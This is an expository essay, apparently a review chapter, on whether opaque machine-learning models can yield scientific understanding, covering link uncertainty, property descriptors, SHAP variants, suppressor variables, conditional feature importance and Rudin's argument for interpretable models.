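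The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help people understand, so Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty explains the difference. Räz and Beisbart accept the cases but point out that they don't show opacity is irrelevant. Similarly, if three wheat fields get the same rain but different amounts of nitrogen, and their yields differ, this shows that nitrogen matters but not that rain doesn't.

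The melanoma case also looks weaker on closer inspection. Medical evidence links melanoma to the appearance of moles, but it supports this network only if the network uses the appearance of moles. Suppose doctors tended to lay a ruler beside any mole that worried them before photographing it. A network could then do very well by detecting rulers. The medical evidence would still be sound but irrelevant to that network, and we could discover this only by finding out what the network relies on.

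### How a network learns and what it has learned

Räz and Beisbart also doubt that a deep network is much like a factorial program. What a factorial program should compute can be stated in one line. A network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶, and the standard data set gives the right answer for 70,000. Neither f, the function that gives the right answer for every image, nor h, the function that the network computes, has a short description. Schelling chose the rule for his checkerboard and could reason about what it would do, whereas the network's rule came from training.

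Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it has learned. Boge largely grants Sullivan's point about the first, since people can do without the details of training, much as they can without the details of a simulation's code. Not knowing what the network has learned is more serious, because that knowledge may be what would help scientists understand f.

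Boge supports the distinction with two studies. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby measured how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and about the right answer as training went on. They could use arbitrary patterns of dots because they were studying how networks learn, not what the dots meant. In the other study, Spencer Chang and colleagues trained a network to separate signs of a hypothetical new particle from background events. They then adjusted the data to remove all information about one physical quantity at a time, and checked how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer pick it out once they removed information about its mass. For another version, the network kept some of its ability until they also removed information about a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off. From these tests they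 could learn which quantities the network relied on, but not how training had led it to rely on them.

But Chang and colleagues worked with simulated data and knew the physics behind them, so they knew which quantities to try removing. Boge worries about real exploration, especially with networks that sort unlabelled data into groups. Such a network might pick out a new phenomenon using a feature that physicists have no concept for, and the physicists would then have made a discovery without knowing what to test next.

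In the factorial example, the climate scientist doesn't know which program is running, and so doesn't know how it works, but does know that it computes factorials. The example therefore gives no reason to tolerate ignorance of what a network has learned. Sullivan doesn't quite say that it does, since the user is supposed to know roughly which features matter. The disagreement is over whether post-hoc methods can supply that knowledge.

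In 2022 Sullivan thought post-hoc explanations could connect models to human knowledge well enough. Räz and Beisbart are less confident. A saliency map describes how a model behaves close to one input, and the model may behave quite differently for another input that looks similar. They also cite tests by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in which some widely used saliency methods proved insensitive to the model or to its training data. Sullivan's own later doubts about LIME and SHAP, in *SIDEs*, also support this caution.

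### Ink, maps and asthma

In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Shech and Tamir (2023) argue that directly analyzing a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, can improve understanding of the phenomenon being modeled. They agree with Sullivan that some details never matter, such as whether a map is in red or blue ink. But a map's topology (which places connect to which) can matter, and they think some of what goes on in a network is more like topology than ink.

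Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, answers with the example of a program that draws a map of New York's subway. The map must connect the right stations, but how the program works out the connections can stay hidden, as long as the user knows that the program's goal is to draw the subway. Sullivan doubts that any detail is relevant or irrelevant in itself, because relevance depends on what one is trying to understand. Even the choice of programming language matters to someone studying why software crashes.

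Evidence linking a model to the world does seem to matter more than opacity, but this doesn't help much with neural networks. A passenger can check a subway map by taking the train, but a biologist who wants to know whether h has the right connections between cell types and diabetes has no complete account of those connections to compare it with, and may have to look for them inside h.

Shech and Tamir also divide link uncertainty into two kinds. People may lack evidence that the model is connected to the phenomenon at all, or the data and model may misrepresent the phenomenon. Sullivan largely welcomes the division and illustrates the second problem with a network that predicted which patients arriving at hospital with pneumonia would die. It was meant partly to identify patients who could safely recover at home, but it classed those with asthma as low risk. The pattern in the data was real,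 because hospitals put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care and fewer of them died, but it wasn't a reliable guide to who could safely go home.

In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), Sullivan uses the same case to argue that opacity is mainly an "external" problem of connecting the model to its target. On this view, researchers can already learn enough about the model's inner workings with available methods. How strong the connection must be then depends partly on how much harm a mistake could do, and in this case a mistake would have harmed patients with asthma.

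The way the mistake was discovered suggests that a model's inner workings matter more than Sullivan's view allows. Researchers trained a second model, made of rules that people could read, on the same data and found a rule linking asthma to a low risk of death. They inferred that the opaque network had probably learned the same rule, and decided not to use the network. Recognising the rule as dangerous took medical knowledge, so Sullivan is right that external evidence was essential. But the doctors could apply that knowledge only once they had a rule to judge, which they got by reading a model.

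Räz and Beisbart conclude that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model are not independent. Learning what h relies on can reduce link uncertainty, and reducing link uncertainty usually teaches people something about h. If so, it makes little sense to ask which of the two really limits understanding.

### Which kind of understanding

Räz and Beisbart mainly object that Sullivan's claim is plausible only for a weak kind of understanding. It is hard to deny that people can use a network they don't understand to make predictions, find correlations or get ideas for further research, and this may add up to some objectual understanding, the grasp of how the parts of a domain relate. Explanatory understanding requires something close to a correct explanation of why f behaves as it does, and Räz and Beisbart think this requires knowing why the network's predictions succeed.

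Räz and Beisbart argue that nobody yet has a satisfactory general explanation of why deep networks do well on new data. In one experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on a set of training images. Deep networks still learned the labels, which no longer had any pattern and so could only be memorised. Networks trained on the correct labels do well on new images, although a network able to memorise its training data might be expected to simply memorise it and fail on new images. Existing theory could not explain this, and by 2021 researchers had explained it mainly for simplified models. Without an explanation, Räz and Beisbart say, some networks may be succeeding for the wrong reasons.

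They hope that mathematical guarantees of good performance, even in the worst case, would help rule out such networks. This part of the argument is less convincing, because such guarantees usually assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A network that relies on the darkness of one hospital's slides could therefore meet such a guarantee. A biologist needs to know which features this particular h uses, and a general theory of why networks work might not provide that knowledge.

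Räz and Beisbart's argument about how-possibly explanations is stronger. The checkerboard model offers a possible cause of segregation, whereas Deep Patient shows only that schizophrenia can be predicted and offers no possible cause of it.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, develops this doubt into an objection to the whole comparison with toy models, which are very simple, unrealistic models such as the checkerboard. Jensen thinks Sullivan overstates how much machine-learning models explain, and instead compares them to "phenomenological" models, which fit the observations without giving a mechanism. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) make the same comparison in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*.

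A standard example of a phenomenological model is Johannes Rydberg's formula for the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen gives off:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

R is a constant of about 10.97 million per metre, and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ the larger. Setting them to 2 and 3 gives a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, which is hydrogen's red line. Physicists had good evidence for the formula, and no serious doubt about its link to hydrogen, more than twenty years before Niels Bohr's model of the atom offered a mechanism to explain it.

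Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and thinks it is the real obstacle to gaining understanding from machine-learning models. Schelling proposed a mechanism without evidence that it operated in real cities. The builders of Deep Patient had records from hundreds of thousands of patients, but no mechanism. This difference affects what researchers should do next. Clark knew what to look for because Schelling's checkerboard model already included a cause, whereas someone who wants to connect Deep Patient to the biology of schizophrenia has to think of one first.

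Jensen's term seems to fit most scientific uses of networks better than Sullivan's, but it does not cover the whole problem. If Deep Patient partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, it is also unclear whether its patterns concern disease.

Sullivan's answer to Shech and Tamir narrows the gap a little. Shech and Tamir suggest that these models help people understand relationships among features in the data, and that it is a mistake to expect causal explanations too. Sullivan replies that scientists use relationships in data as a means to understanding something else. A model can lead people to an explanation without being one itself, though they then have to support that explanation with further research. This makes the network more like a source of leads than like the checkerboard.

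### Whether a model has to resemble its target

Sullivan has since addressed another doubt, that h might be too unlike f to represent it at all. The melanoma network, for example, receives images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and converted into lists of colour values, and performs calculations that correspond to nothing in the skin.

Sullivan denies that representation requires resemblance. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted looks less like him than the original does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it. To learn from a representation, we need a key that translates facts about it into true claims about its target. In Schelling's checkerboard model, for example, segregation is inevitable. The philosopher James Nguyen translates this into the weaker claim that a city whose residents mildly prefer similar neighbours is *susceptible* to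 segregation.

A network needs a post-hoc method to translate its weights into features that people can recognise, and a second key to translate those features into a cautious claim about the world, for instance that certain differences in pigment may indicate melanoma. Those who still think that representation requires resemblance can ask instead whether the network's idealisations fail, though Sullivan leaves what counts as failure for later work. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, likewise argues that deep networks are best understood as highly idealised models.

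Everyone knows the key to the inverted photograph, but Sullivan admits that the key to a network may be unknown. Giving up resemblance therefore removes one objection without supplying the missing link between model and world.

Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that nobody looks for a key in ordinary practice. Users of a traditional model agree on what its parts stand for and reason from the parts to the world, whereas users of a general-purpose network mostly read off its output and infer that the world is like that. Kieval doesn't think post-hoc methods supply a key, because they mainly explain the activity of the network. Showing that h uses information about some feature of f does not yet give people a way to reason about f.

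Kieval suggests that scientists can build what they know into the structure of a network before training it. For example, the design of the protein model AlphaFold2 reflects the triangle inequality: the distance between two amino acids can't be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Nobody can read the trained network, but its builders have some reason to expect that it has learned real structure. This approach can strengthen the link between model and world without making h any less opaque, which fits Sullivan's view. It may not be common, however. Termine and colleagues argue that people who build machine-learning models mostly pay little attention to the theory of the field they are working in, and Kieval says that off-the-shelf networks are widely used.

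### Where Sullivan and Oh part

Sullivan and Oh agree that an opaque model can help people understand nature and that outside evidence is needed. Oh attributes the justification to the whole cycle, in which post-hoc methods play an active part, whereas Sullivan attributes it to the evidence linking the model to the world. For Sullivan, a post-hoc method is one possible aid among several, including comparing different models and running a clinical trial.

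In the earlier wheat example, an attribution method pointed to hedges, and an agronomist proposed that they shelter the crop. If the windbreak trial succeeds, Sullivan can say that the trial justifies the belief about shelter, wherever the idea came from. This is simpler than Oh's account and does not require showing that the explanation e was itself evidence.

But the trial supports a claim about wind and wheat, while Sullivan's link is supposed to connect the model h to the wheat. If the attribution method was wrong and h never used the distance to a hedge, the agronomist would have learned something true about wheat by luck, and the link between h and the wheat would be as uncertain as before. The trial reduces link uncertainty only if h uses the features that the explanation e attributes to it, so Sullivan's account needs faithful explanations wherever researchers depend on them to find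 out what to test.

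## The view that an explanation can be a statistical estimate

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only h, so researchers need a rule for when a fact about h is also a fact about f. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) offer the most exact one in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*. Training a model to predict well moves it towards a particular statistical quantity, which is a property of the phenomenon, not of any model. If that quantity answers a scientific question, a suitable calculation on h gives an approximate answer, and researchers can use statistical theory to estimate its likely error.

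They call such a calculation a property descriptor (D). D takes the whole model h as input and returns an answer to a question stated in advance. A sample average works similarly. Pollsters calculate the average age of 1,000 voters mainly to estimate the average age of all voters.

This exactness comes from defining the phenomenon narrowly. Freiesleben and colleagues take f to be a set of measured variables, the inputs X and the outcome Y, with an unknown joint probability distribution. For the pancreas study, f would then be how slide features and diagnoses occur together, not the process in the body that causes them to do so.

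### Models whose parts mean something

In Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², every symbol stands for something, such as a mass or a distance. Freiesleben and colleagues call models like this "elementwise representational". Scientists can learn about the world by looking at one part of such a model at a time.

Their running example is an imaginary researcher, Laura, who wants to know how students' language skills relate to their maths skills. She has real data from Portuguese schools, with grades from 0 to 20 and attributes such as age, study time and parents' education. She begins with a straight line:

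predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77x

where x is the student's Portuguese grade minus the average Portuguese grade, 12.55. Both numbers mean something. A student with an average Portuguese grade should get about 10.46 in maths, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 in maths (the 95% confidence interval is 0.63 to 0.91).

Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the attributes. The mean squared error on held-out students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so the typical error falls from 4 grade points to about 3. This comparison favors the network because the line had only one input. A linear equation with all the attributes would have been a fairer comparison. The network also has no counterpart to the 0.77, since a large weight in its first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on the other weights.

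Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that meaning can be found in a network's individual units, though some researchers hope to find it there. They show a single unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Some training techniques also discourage units from having separate meanings, for instance by switching off a random selection of them at each step. Freiesleben and colleagues call the analysis of single elements "hopeless", which seems too strong, because they also cite image generators in which changing certain units changes the matching objects in the picture. Their own proposal doesn't depend on this claim, because it treats h as a "holistic" representation of f, meaning that h represents f only as a whole, and D needs only the inputs and outputs of h.

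### What the best possible model would be

What h represents as a whole depends on how its builders score its errors during training. Suppose three students have identical recorded attributes but get maths grades of 8, 10 and 15. Any model has to predict the same grade for all three. Predicting their mean, 11, gives squared errors of 9, 1 and 16, a total of 26. Predicting their median, 10, gives 29, and no other number does better than the mean. In general, for any prediction c,

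E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)²

The model cannot affect the variance term, which comes from differences between students with the same attributes. The other term is zero only when c is the expected outcome. The best possible predictor under squared error is therefore

h*(x) = E[Y | X = x]

or the average outcome among all cases with inputs x. Under absolute error, it is the median outcome instead. When the score is simply the share of cases that a classifier gets wrong, it is the most probable class, and some other scoring rules lead to the full set of probabilities.

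h* would be the same if nobody had ever trained a model, which is why a network with meaningless weights can carry information about f. It also gives more precise content to the idea of a link between model and world that Sullivan thinks matters most. For this kind of question, the link is the closeness of h to h*.

The test error does not measure this closeness directly. If the recorded attributes are only weakly predictive of maths grades, even h* will make large errors. Most of Laura's test error of 8.9 might be unavoidable, or a better model might halve it.

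### Auditing a model and inferring with one

Freiesleben and colleagues think many disputes about explanation methods come from confusing two purposes, auditing and scientific inference. An auditor wants to know about h itself and has something to check it against, such as known right answers or a legal standard. For example, darkening a slide to see whether the prediction changes is an audit. Someone doing scientific inference provisionally relies on h to learn something not yet known about f.

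An auditor may reasonably ask what h predicts for a 15-year-old with a combination of attributes that no real student has, because the answer might reveal a bug. For inference about students, however, D should use only realistic combinations. Predictions for unrealistic ones have no fact about students to match, and they are close to arbitrary because h had no such cases to learn from.

Freiesleben and colleagues say scientists should audit and improve a model several times before drawing conclusions from it. Oh describes a similar cycle, but it starts from what the explanation method happens to show, whereas Laura has to state her question before she chooses a method.

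### From a question to a curve

Laura wants to know what maths grade to expect from a student with a given Portuguese grade. Let Y be the maths grade, L the Portuguese grade and R the rest of the attributes. She wants E[Y | L].

Next she has to check that the best possible model would answer this question, since if h* could not answer it, no approximation to h* will. h* gives E[Y | L, R], the expected maths grade for a student whose attributes are all known, so she has to get rid of R. A standard result called the tower rule allows this:

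E[Y | L] = E[ E[Y | L, R] | L ] = E[ h*(L, R) | L ]

Suppose that, among students with a 12 in Portuguese, 60% study a lot and have an expected maths grade of 12, while 40% study little and have an expected grade of 9. The expected grade for the whole group is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 9 = 10.8. Besides h*, this calculation requires the 60% and the 40%, which describe how the other attributes are distributed among these students. Given this additional knowledge, h* determines the answer, and the question is called "identifiable".

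The descriptor is the same calculation applied to the model she actually has:

D(h)(l) = E[ h(L, R) | L = l ]

Plotting it for every grade l gives a conditional partial dependence curve. The better-known partial dependence curve averages over all students at every grade, so it would combine a Portuguese grade of 4 with the attributes of the best students in the school. D also has to be continuous, so that a small difference between h and h* makes only a small difference to the answer.

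Laura then estimates the curve by averaging the network's predictions at each Portuguese grade. Because some grades have very few students, she adds six copies of the data, each with the Portuguese grades shifted up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. She justifies the shifts by saying that students have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. The estimate relies on her judgement more than is apparent from the formula. The point on the curve for a 7 now depends partly on students who really got a 10, and it will be about right only if those students otherwise resemble students who got a 7.

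The estimated curve rises steeply between Portuguese grades of about 8 and 17 and is fairly flat outside that range. The last step, working out the uncertainty, shows that Laura can trust her estimates only within that range. There are few students outside it, so the true curve there could be far from the estimated one, and Laura shouldn't conclude from the flat parts that language skills stop mattering at the extremes.

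### Two sources of error

Laura's estimate can be wrong because the network differs from the best predictor, or because she has too few students to calculate the curve for the network exactly:

model error = the distance between D(h*) and D(h)

estimation error = the distance between D(h) and her estimate of D(h)

She can reduce the estimation error by collecting attributes from more students, even if she doesn't know their maths grades, but she needs a better h to reduce the model error. Most of her uncertainty comes from the model.

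To measure it, she can retrain the network on many resampled versions of the data and see how much the curve moves. But this reveals only part of the model error. With squared distances, its expected value is

E[model error] = (D(h*) − E[D(h)])² + Var(D(h))

and retraining estimates only the variance. To turn that into a confidence interval for f, Freiesleben and colleagues have to assume that the learning procedure is unbiased, so that it would arrive at h* on average over many training sets. They say plainly that this assumption is strong and that nobody can test it.

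The assumption could easily fail. Many training procedures penalise large weights because this usually improves predictions. Suppose the true curve rises by 0.8 of a maths point for each Portuguese point, and the penalty flattens the estimate to 0.6. A hundred retrained networks might give slopes within 0.02 of one another, so Laura's interval would be narrow but exclude the true value. Without the assumption, the interval shows how much the answer varies between training runs, which is useful but isn't the uncertainty about f.

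Even so, this is a clear advance on Oh, who leaves the bounds to future work. It separates the errors that more data can reveal from one that more data can't, and it states the assumption that covers the rest.

### When the detour through a model is worthwhile

Laura could answer her question without a neural network, by grouping the students by Portuguese grade and averaging their actual maths grades. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about importance scores in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. An ordinary statistical test may be simpler if the question is only whether one input is associated with the outcome.

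Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when something else would be more reliable. They recommend it when inputs are easy to get and outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future. Suppose researchers have rainfall and soil data for 30,000 wheat fields but yields for only 300. They could train h on the 300 and average its predictions over all 30,000, using the model to interpolate between the measured yields. The model cannot be trusted for a climate unlike any in the data.

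The method is also harder to apply than the grades example suggests. To average over the attributes that go with a given Portuguese grade, Laura has to know which attributes those are. With hundreds of correlated inputs, estimating this can be harder than the original prediction problem. The method is even harder to apply to images, because scientists ask about islets and nerves while the model's inputs are pixels. Somebody has to translate between the two before D can be used to answer the scientists' questions.

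### An input that carries only noise

Another example shows how much depends on the question. An electrode on the scalp picks up a brain signal s together with interference d from a muscle. A second electrode picks up only the interference. Let s and d be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variances. The task is to recover the signal, so

Y = s, X₁ = s + d, X₂ = d

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a simple example to show the danger of reading a model's weights as importance. The inputs are X₁ = s + d and X₂ = d, where s is the signal to be predicted and d is noise. The model h = X₁ − X₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, which suggests that the inputs matter equally, although X₂ contains no signal. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable because it helps by removing noise from X₁.

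At a moment when s = 3 and d = 2, the inputs are X₁ = 5 and X₂ = 2, and the prediction is 3. The average prediction is 0, so SHAP has to divide 3 between the two inputs. The two ways of filling in an unknown input give two versions of SHAP.

*Interventional* SHAP draws the missing value independently of the known one. For a linear model, each input then gets its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so X₁ gets 1 × (5 − 0) = 5 and X₂ gets −1 × (2 − 0) = −2.

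*Conditional* SHAP draws only values that fit the known one. If X₁ = 5 is all that anyone knows, the signal and the interference are equally likely to have produced it, so the expected prediction is 2.5. If X₂ = 2 is all that anyone knows, the expected prediction is still 0, because the interference reveals nothing about the signal. With both known, it is 3. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ₁ = ½[(2.5 − 0) + (3 − 0)] = 2.75

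φ₂ = ½[(0 − 0) + (3 − 2.5)] = 0.25

The conditional dependence curve gives yet another result. For X₂ it is E[h | X₂ = z] = E[s] = 0 for every z, which is a flat line, while for X₁ it is z/2. All these numbers are correct, but they answer different questions:

| Question | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| What share of this prediction does the input get if we ignore how the inputs are related? (interventional SHAP) | +5 | −2 |
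| What share does it get if we respect how they are related? (conditional SHAP) | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| How much does the expected outcome rise per unit of this input, if we know nothing else? (slope of the conditional curve) | 0.5 | 0 |
| How much of the variance of Y would the best model leave unexplained without this input? | all | half |
| How much would Y change if someone altered this reading by hand? | not at all | not at all |

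Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers about such variables in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs to know where a brain function originates, so the large weight on X₂ would be dangerously misleading. Someone who wants to communicate with a paralysed patient needs only to extract the signal accurately, for which the second electrode is very useful.

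Their remedy for linear models is to replace each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output. Here Cov(X₂, h) = Cov(d, s) = 0, so X₂ gets a value of zero. This is the right answer about which electrode carries the signal, although it would be wrong as an account of how h works, since h depends on X₂. A calculation can therefore misdescribe how h works and still give a correct answer about f, so a scientist does not always need faithfulness to h.

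Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort explanation methods by what they count as an unimportant input. Such an input might be unrelated to the outcome on its own, add nothing once the other inputs are known, be removable without making the best prediction worse, have no effect on the output of h, or have no causal effect on the outcome. X₂ is unimportant in the first and last of these senses and important in the other three. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat two methods as interchangeable, or test one against the other, unless both measure the same kind of importance.

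### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years about which version of SHAP is better. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Dominik Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every use, while Kjersti Aas and colleagues object that it tests the model on cases that never occur. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on what one wants to explain.

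They tried interventional and conditional SHAP on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set them to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. Conditional SHAP had given some credit to features the model didn't use, and changing those features didn't affect the prediction.

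In the other experiment, they took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and invented a drug response equal to the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus some noise. They then trained a model that uses as few genes as possible. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. When several genes rise and fall together, such a model tends to pick one of them, which may not be one that affects the response. Conditional SHAP also gives the others some credit.

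The gene experiment is good evidence that conditional SHAP can produce a better list of candidates for testing. It doesn't show that a gene's score measures its effect, because the method also assigns importance to genes that have no effect but are correlated with genes that do. For example, Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still assigned body mass index some importance.

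"True to the data" is also a loose description of a number like 2.75, which is the average of what X₁ reveals on its own (2.5) and what it adds once X₂ is known (3). Each of those two values answers a clear question, but it is hard to think of a scientific question that their average answers. Freiesleben and colleagues do list an input's "fair share" of a prediction among the questions that descriptors can be used to answer, but that makes the quantity well defined, not necessarily useful.

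Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, agree that explanations are statistics, meaning simple summaries of complicated functions. But they think a summary is useful only if it is clear how it relates to some intuitive question, and that most attribution methods fail this test. These methods are all supposed to measure which features are "important", but they often give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Scientists regularly misread even p-values, which have a clear meaning, so they are likely to misread attributions more often.

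The suppressor example supports this criticism but also suggests a way to answer it. The methods give conflicting results for X₂ because "important" is ambiguous, and the conflict disappears once someone specifies the question they are asking. This is the main advantage of starting with the question, as Laura did.

### Importance scores that come with guarantees

Recent work tries to establish what researchers can conclude about the data from each kind of importance score. Permutation importance, a common score, measures how much the model's error rises when one input's values are shuffled among the cases. Ewald and colleagues show how it can mislead. They generated data with two nearly identical inputs unrelated to the outcome, and fitted a model that explained 99.7% of the variance in new cases. The fitted equation included 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. In unshuffled data, these terms almost cancel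 and barely affect the predictions. Shuffling x₁ alone stops them cancelling, so the error rises and x₁ looks important.

Conditional permutation avoids this by shuffling only the part of an input that the other inputs do not predict. For the wheat model, researchers would predict each field's nitrogen from its other features, shuffle the prediction errors among the fields, and add them back to the predictions. If this is done well, each field gets a nitrogen level that is plausible given its other features.

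The resulting score is unusual in that it can be informative even when h is a poor approximation to h*. If nitrogen provides no information about yield beyond what the other inputs provide, swapping one plausible nitrogen level for another does not change the average error of any model. So if the error rises by more than chance would explain, nitrogen must carry some additional information about yield. If the error does not rise, nitrogen may still carry additional information that h does not use.

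This weakens the worry about model error, but it requires researchers to know which nitrogen levels are plausible. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove that if an input adds nothing, its score still goes to zero as long as either the model or the method of drawing plausible values is accurate. A model that has learned to ignore nitrogen gives the same predictions however badly someone shuffles the nitrogen values. The main alternative, retraining the model without nitrogen and comparing the two, requires both models to be accurate or their errors to cancel.

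The size of the score, however, depends on the method. In the suppressor example, the best model without X₂ has a squared error equal to half the variance of Y, so half the variance is the natural measure of what X₂ contributes. Conditional permutation gives the whole variance, and ordinary permutation gives twice the variance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues provide a correction that makes conditional permutation estimate the natural measure, along with a test that limits false positives.

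*xplainfi* (2026) describes an R package that calculates several of these scores, with statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for the same standards throughout interpretability research, namely that the data should be able to distinguish between rival answers and that each answer should be reported with its uncertainty.

### Association and cause

All of these guarantees concern association. Laura's curve gives the maths grade to expect from a student with a 15 in Portuguese, but it does not show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. Tutoring might help students read the questions, or both grades might reflect how much a student works. E[Y | X] could be the same in either case, so we couldn't tell which is true even if we knew h*.

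The word "interventional" can mislead readers, since interventional SHAP intervenes only on the inputs to the model h. In *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, Freiesleben (2022) therefore separates the question of whether an explanation is about the model or the phenomenon from the question of whether it is associative or causal.

With additional assumptions, a curve from h can estimate a causal effect. The main assumption is that the other inputs include enough of the common causes of the input and the outcome, and no variables that would create a misleading association between them. The curve to use is then the *ordinary* partial dependence curve, which averages over everyone, although it was the wrong one for Laura's question. The assumption fails in the electrode example, where the ordinary curve for X₂ has a slope of −1 even though X₂ has no effect on Y. X₁ depends on both the signal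 and the interference, which are unrelated, so holding X₁ fixed makes them look related.

An input can also have a causal effect without adding information beyond what the other inputs provide. Raskutti and colleagues consider a chain in which X affects M and M affects Y. If rain affects wheat only through soil moisture, and the model's inputs include an exact measurement of moisture, rainfall adds nothing to the prediction. A conditional importance score for rainfall would correctly be zero, but a farmer who concluded that irrigation was pointless would be wrong, because watering the soil raises its moisture, which affects the wheat.

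Random assignment is the clearest way to connect association with cause. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if researchers assign an input's values at random, the input is unrelated to the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on the outcome. Biologists come close to this in experiments that switch off one gene at a time and record how the cell's other genes respond. But researchers still have to test for effects specific to each gene. Cells react to the disturbance itself, whichever gene the experimenters choose, so a model can do well by predicting this general reaction without having learned what any particular gene does.

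## The view that opaque models should be replaced, not explained

A property descriptor can give a good answer about f even if nobody can interpret h, as long as h predicts well. Others think scientists would do better to train an interpretable model. The best-known argument for this is in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin writes mainly about courts, hospitals and banks, and uses "explanation" for an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. But Oh treats the argument as a leading objection to post-hoc methods in science, and much of it applies there too.

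### Why a simpler account has to be wrong somewhere

Rudin's argument is one side of the factivity dilemma. If an explanation e matched the model h on every input, people could use e instead of h, so any e simple enough to read must differ from an unreadable h somewhere. As Rudin puts it, "Explanations must be wrong." An e that agrees with h 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users usually can't tell when. Rudin concludes that they can't trust e, and therefore can't trust h either.

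That conclusion suits courts better than laboratories. A judge who relies on a wrong explanation may keep someone in prison. But a biologist who tests ten leads from e and finds that nine are right has done very well.

The argument also assumes that e is meant to reproduce the outputs of h. This is true of LIME, which fits a simple equation to h, but not of a property descriptor. Laura's curve is an average of her network's predictions, and an average can be exactly right even if nobody could reconstruct the network from it. Rudin partly allows for this by suggesting that people call such things "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

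A summary can still leave out what people most want to know. Rudin shows two saliency maps of the same photograph of a dog. One map highlights the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other highlights the evidence that it is a transverse flute, but they look essentially the same. The maps show which part of the picture matters to the network, but not what the network does with that part.

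### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that replacing an opaque model with a readable one must make predictions much worse, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. For example, American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score that needs more than 130 inputs, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted this about as well.

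An algorithm found those rules by looking for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using messy electrical records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. This closely resembles Oh's cycle, in which specialists use their knowledge to correct a model, except that it didn't need a post-hoc method.

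Since then researchers have compared readable and opaque models on a much larger scale. The readable ones that do best are often generalised additive models, which have the form

h(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Training finds the shape of each g, which people can then plot. An additive wheat model would have one graph for rainfall, another for nitrogen and perhaps a surface for the two together. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. On 300 tabular datasets, an additive model from *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at classification.

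Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested their additive model on unfamiliar data. They removed a region from the middle of each table, trained the model on the rest and tested it on the missing region. They did the same with LightGBM, a popular opaque method that adds up many decision trees. Both did worse than usual, but the additive model's performance dropped less on 18 of the 22 tables in the final comparison. The typical advantage was about 0.12 in R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for. This is encouraging for science, where new cases are often unlike the old ones. However, predicting within a gap in the data is easier than predicting beyond the data's range, where the climate network failed.

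Other comparisons are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark that rates methods by how often they beat one another, using the Elo system from chess. Its additive model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, scored 1292 at best, against 1569 for a neural network. With that gap, the network should do better on about five tables in six. The ratings count a narrow win the same as a wide one, but the benchmark also measures how much switching from each method to the best one for each table would reduce error. The average reduction was about 14% for the additive model and about 6% for the neural network.

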